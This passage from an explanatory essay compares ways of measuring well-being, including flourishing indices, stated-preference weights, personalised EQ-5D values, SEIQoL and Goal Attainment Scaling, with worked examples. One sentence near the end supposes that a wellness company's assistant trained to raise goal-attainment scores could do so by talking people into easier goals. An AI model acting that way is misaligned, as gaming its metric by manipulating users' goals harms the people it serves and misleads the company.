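| Sweden | 7.04 | 7.4 | 7.10 |

Brazil scores well above Sweden on well-being if financial security isn't counted, and Sweden scores slightly higher if it is. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether financial security is part of well-being or only a cause of it.

Switching from an index of several goods to a single question can change the order of countries even more. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* uses data on 1.2 million people in 162 countries from 2009 to 2019. On its own index of flourishing, Indonesia came 10th and Uzbekistan 5th. When people placed their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, Indonesia came 89th and Uzbekistan 59th. An organization trying to help the worst-off countries would choose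 differently depending on the measure.

However, these surveys measure how much of each good people say they have, not how much they care about it. The researchers, rather than the respondents, chose how much each good counts toward the total. If Wen scored 9 on meaning and 3 on happiness, the Global Flourishing Study would give her the same total as someone with those two scores reversed, even if both cared far more about meaning.

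### What Americans say they would trade

To find out how much each good matters to people, researchers have to make them choose between goods. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues did this in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012; published in the American Economic Review in 2014). They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, then asked 4,608 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options. One option might offer much better health and the other a somewhat stronger sense of purpose, with everything else about equal. A computer picked the aspects at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced people's choices.

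Of the 113 aspects in the personal choices, 111 had a positive weight, meaning people generally wanted more of them. The overall well-being of oneself and one's family ranked first, followed by the family's happiness, one's own health, and being a good, moral person who lives by one's values. Life satisfaction ranked 11th and "how happy you feel" 39th. People therefore said they would sometimes accept a less satisfying life in exchange for something else, which is evidence against treating the wellness company's question as a measure of everything they want.

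Different groups of people had similar priorities. The correlations between groups' weights ranged from 0.86 for liberals and moderates to 0.91 for men and women, where 1 would mean that two groups' weights rose and fell together perfectly. But some aspects of well-being mattered much more to one group than to another.

| Aspect | Rank in one group | Rank in the other | Smaller weight as a share of the larger |
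|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of purpose | 9th, more religious | 72nd, less religious | 60% |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 5th, older than 45 | 35th, younger than 45 | 65% |
| Life satisfaction | 5th, higher income | 41st, lower income | 70% |
| Mental health and emotional stability | 6th, women | 23rd, men | 71% |

The ranks exaggerate these differences because many aspects in the middle of the list had nearly equal weights. Still, after Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for differences in the groups' average weights, a sense of purpose had only about three fifths as much weight among the less religious as among the more religious.

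Group averages can also hide disagreement within each group. Suppose half of all men give achievement a weight of 0.8 and relationships 0.2, the other half do the opposite, and women split the same way. Men and women then both average 0.5 for each, though nobody has those weights. Benjamin and colleagues could not rule out this kind of disagreement, because each person made only eleven personal choices, far too few to estimate each person's 113 weights. They pooled everyone's answers and acknowledged that this is strictly justified only if people would make the same trade-offs.

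### Personal values for states of health

Health economists have measured how much individuals differ, but over fewer goods. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 3,125 possible states. Health services usually value these states with one set of weights for a whole country.

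Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, instead interviewed people and asked each one directly how important the dimensions and levels were. Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022), in *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, turned the interview into an online survey that takes about seven minutes. People rank the dimensions, give 100 points to removing extreme problems on the top one, and score the others relative to it. They also say how bad each level is and which states, if any, would be worse than being dead.

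Schneider and colleagues piloted the survey with 50 people in Britain.

| Dimension | Ranked it first | Average points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 30% | 85 | 24 |
| Pain or discomfort | 46% | 83 | 26 |
| Self-care | 16% | 77 | 30 |
| Usual activities | 2% | 70 | 30 |
| Anxiety or depression | 6% | 68 | 31 |

The average points for the five dimensions differ by at most 17, but each dimension's standard deviation is larger than that. People disagreed even more about the worst possible state. On a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, their values for it ranged from 0.7 to −3.2, with an average of −0.4.

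As with Ana's plans, different weights can reverse a decision. Suppose a drug would reduce a patient's pain from severe to slight but worsen his mobility problems from slight to moderate. Suppose also that slight problems lower a patient's score by 0.1 of the dimension's weight, moderate problems by 0.5 and severe problems by 0.7. A patient who gives pain a weight of 0.3 and mobility 0.1 gains 0.3 × 0.6 from the pain relief and loses 0.1 × 0.4 from the worse mobility, for a net gain of 0.14. A patient with these weights swapped has a net loss of 0.06.

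Some of the measured spread is error. In the pilot, 60 percent of participants gave points that contradicted the ranking they had just made, though some participants in earlier interviews had changed their order deliberately. Schneider, Devlin and colleagues later used the method with 874 people in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (2024). Participants' personal weights predicted 78 percent of the choices left out of the estimation. This suggests the weights contain real information, although average weights might have predicted many of the same choices.

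Dowie (2026), in *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets*, cites the British finding that all the recorded demographic characteristics together explained only 8 percent of the variation in people's weights. A system that guessed Wen's weights from her age, income and religion would therefore often be wrong.

Dowie wants doctors to use each patient's own weights when comparing treatments and to show the national weights beside them. A health service would still use the national weights to decide which treatments it can afford. A patient's own weights might reasonably lead her to prefer surgery to the drug that guidelines recommend trying first. Dowie offers the scheme as a prototype for a clinical trial, so nobody yet knows whether it would lead to better decisions.

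### SEIQoL

The health questionnaire lets people choose their own weights, but everyone has to use the same five dimensions. The Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, or SEIQoL, lets them choose the dimensions too. *Comparison of two instruments for measurement of quality of life* describes a short version with three steps:

1. The person names the five areas of life that matter most to her.
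2. She rates how each one is going, from 0 for the worst possible to 100 for the best possible.
3. She adjusts the slices of a pie chart to show how much each area matters, so that the weights add up to 100 percent.

The index is the sum of her ratings multiplied by their weights. Wen might answer as follows.

| Area Wen names | Rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her thesis | 80 | 50% | 40 |
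| Health | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Her parents | 60 | 15% | 9 |
| Friends | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Money | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| **Index** | | | **61** |

With equal weights she would score only 46. A questionnaire with no question about this kind of work would miss half of what matters to her.

Standard and individual measures of quality of life can give quite different results for the same people. *A comparative analysis of health-related and individual quality of life* used both types of measure with people who had Parkinson's disease. Those with worse mobility, daily functioning, communication or emotional well-being on the standard questionnaire tended to score lower on the SEIQoL, the individual measure. But the correlations were only about 0.35 in size, so each domain shared about 12 percent of its variation with the SEIQoL index. Participants were least satisfied with their health and considerably more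 satisfied with family, relationships and autonomy, which they also named among the most important areas of life.

*Domains of quality of life freely expressed by cancer patients* recommends individual measures because they impose no outside value system on the choice of areas or on their importance. This is largely right, but SEIQoL still uses a common procedure, as we would expect from the regress argument. It allows everyone five areas and assumes that a good rating in one can make up for a bad rating in another. The interviewer also frames the exercise with an opening prompt, which in *Age related differences in individual quality of life domains in youth* told young people with diabetes that "happiness and satisfaction in life" depend on the areas they were about to name. A monk who didn't think of his vows as a source of satisfaction might leave them out.

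### Goal Attainment Scaling

Goal Attainment Scaling measures progress towards aims that differ from person to person. Before treatment starts, a patient and a clinician usually agree on one or more goals and describe five possible outcomes for each. The expected outcome scores 0, better outcomes score +1 or +2, and worse ones score −1 or −2. At the end they compare what happened with those descriptions and combine the scores. *The responsiveness of goal attainment scaling using just one goal* gives the usual formula:

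T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²).

Here x is the score on a goal, w is the goal's weight, and ρ is the assumed correlation between scores on different goals, normally 0.3. If the scores on each goal have a standard deviation of 1, the square root is the standard deviation of their weighted sum. Dividing by it puts patients with different numbers of goals on a common scale, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

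Suppose Ana has injured her wrist and sets two goals, to play for an hour without pain and to sleep through the night, each with a weight of 1. She does somewhat better than expected on playing, which scores +1, and as expected on sleep, which scores 0.

- The weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, and multiplying by 10 gives 10.
- The expression under the square root is 0.7 × (1² + 1²) + 0.3 × (1 + 1)² = 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.6, and its square root is about 1.61.
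- T is therefore 50 + 10 / 1.61, or about 56.2.

If playing had a weight of 3, the same results would give her about 58.7.

*Study protocol for The GOAL Trial* interprets a score of 50 as meaning that the patient has met all her goals, but Ana would also get 50 if she scored +1 on playing and −1 on sleep.

### What individual measures cost

Because Goal Attainment Scaling uses a common scale, clinicians can use it to compare goal achievement across groups and individuals, as *Effectiveness of Family–Professional Collaboration on Functional Goals Achievement of Children* says. But this doesn't compare how well people are doing.

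Suppose Tomas aims to have dinner with friends every week but manages it every two weeks, which scores −1. If this is his only goal, his T-score is 40. If he had instead aimed to phone one friend a month and had phoned two, he could have scored +1 and had a T-score of 60, even though he would see less of his friends. *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* accordingly says that the average score is 50 only if people set their goals without bias.

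Researchers can limit this problem. In *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease*, each participant chose a goal before researchers assigned treatments. Easy goals should then be about equally common in every treatment group, so the groups' averages remain comparable. Staff also helped participants refine their goals and checked that the goals were clinically relevant. In *Evaluating Traditional Chinese Medicine Interventions on Chronic Low Back Pain*, the patient rated each goal's importance and the doctor rated its difficulty, and both ratings affected the goal's weight. Such checks make the scores more trustworthy, but they return some authority over the patient's ends to professionals.

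Priorities can also shift during treatment. Suppose that after two months Ana stops caring about auditions and wants to teach children, which requires much less playing. Her original goals would now measure progress towards something she no longer wants. But if she could replace them whenever she liked, she could drop any goal she was about to miss.

Repeating SEIQoL captures new priorities but makes scores harder to compare over time. If Wen's ratings stayed the same while the weight on her thesis fell to 20 percent and the weight on health rose to 50 percent, her index would fall from 61 to 49. One could say that her life had become worse by her current standard, or that only the standard had changed.

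The T scale measures whether someone attained a goal, regardless of how much the goal is worth. *The use of Goal Attainment Scaling in a community health promotion initiative* applies it to running a health information centre in a shopping mall, with levels for the number of volunteers and educational displays. Tomas could score 50 by seeing nobody until spring, whether he was honouring his wife or had given up on other people. Someone has to judge the goal itself, and a clinician who does so needs a view about what is good for Tomas.

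Training the assistant to raise T would therefore be risky for the wellness company, because the assistant could raise T by talking people into easier goals. The company would have to stop the assistant from influencing people's goals or use another measure to check them.

### Shared goods and different weights

The surveys support a common list of goods more than they support common weights on those goods. Americans in very different groups rank family, health and security near the top. Schneider (2026) reports that in a study of health and well-being, pain, mobility and daily activities were the three most important dimensions in all four samples, two of which were groups of patients. But the British health surveys found that individuals differed greatly in how much weight they gave each dimension.

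Some of the agreement comes from the method, since people who choose between aspects on a researcher's list can't add missing ones. Benjamin and colleagues also worded their aspects so that people would want more of each. The Parkinson's study is better evidence of agreement because participants named the areas themselves, and many still named health and family. But these labels are broad, and "family" could mean raising three children for one person and phoning a brother at Christmas for another. A count of the most common answers will also leave out rare ones such as the monk's devotion.

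Some of the disagreement about weights is compatible with a single theory of well-being. People choosing between small improvements may weight them differently just because they start from different positions. Suppose everyone's well-being is √h + √f, where h is health and f is friendship. A small increase in health then adds about 1/(2√h) to well-being per unit, so it is worth more to someone who has less health.

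| | Health | Friendship | Value of a little more health | Value of a little more friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Second person | 9 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

They would make opposite choices even though the same formula describes what is good for both of them. Differences between richer and poorer Americans could have a similar explanation.

This works less well for the health surveys, because every respondent valued the same improvement, from extreme problems to none. But a hedonist could say that walking gives a runner more pleasure than it gives a chess player, so the two of them should weight mobility differently.

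This defence helps the theory more than it helps a planner who uses common weights. Even if a single theory such as hedonism is right for everyone, a single table of weights for everyday goods could be wrong for a great many people. For example, a system that gives everyone the average weight on mobility will misjudge what the runner loses when she can't walk.

### What stated preferences can show

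Benjamin and colleagues say that their central assumption, that people's answers give an unbiased measure of what they prefer, is "surely wrong". People may give the answers that sound best. Power over others, social status, high relative income and fame after death ranked at the bottom of the list, although earlier research suggests that people care a good deal about status. Respondents may have been describing the preferences they would like to have.

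That could be an advantage. If a person's good depends on what she wants after reflection, a survey that makes people stop and think may be better evidence of it than their behaviour. Benjamin and colleagues also think it is better to rely on people's own answers about what they care about than on experts' opinions.

Some problems remain even if everyone answers sincerely. People can be wrong about how an option would turn out, and they may find it hard to imagine a more satisfying life in which everything else stays the same. The aspects also overlap. If someone's life satisfaction depends partly on her family's happiness, an index that includes both will count some of the same good twice.

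How much the answers reveal about a person's good depends on the theory of well-being. On a desire theory, they are direct though imperfect evidence. A hedonist would treat them as predictions about pleasure and could overrule them with better predictions. An objective-list theorist could accept that most people rank health above achievement but deny that this ranking determines how much each contributes to a life. Benjamin and colleagues recognize that their method could serve other theories, and suggest that researchers who believe welfare is life satisfaction ask which option would make a person more satisfied instead of which one she would choose. Wen might answer those two questions differently, and researchers couldn't tell from the survey which answer described her good.
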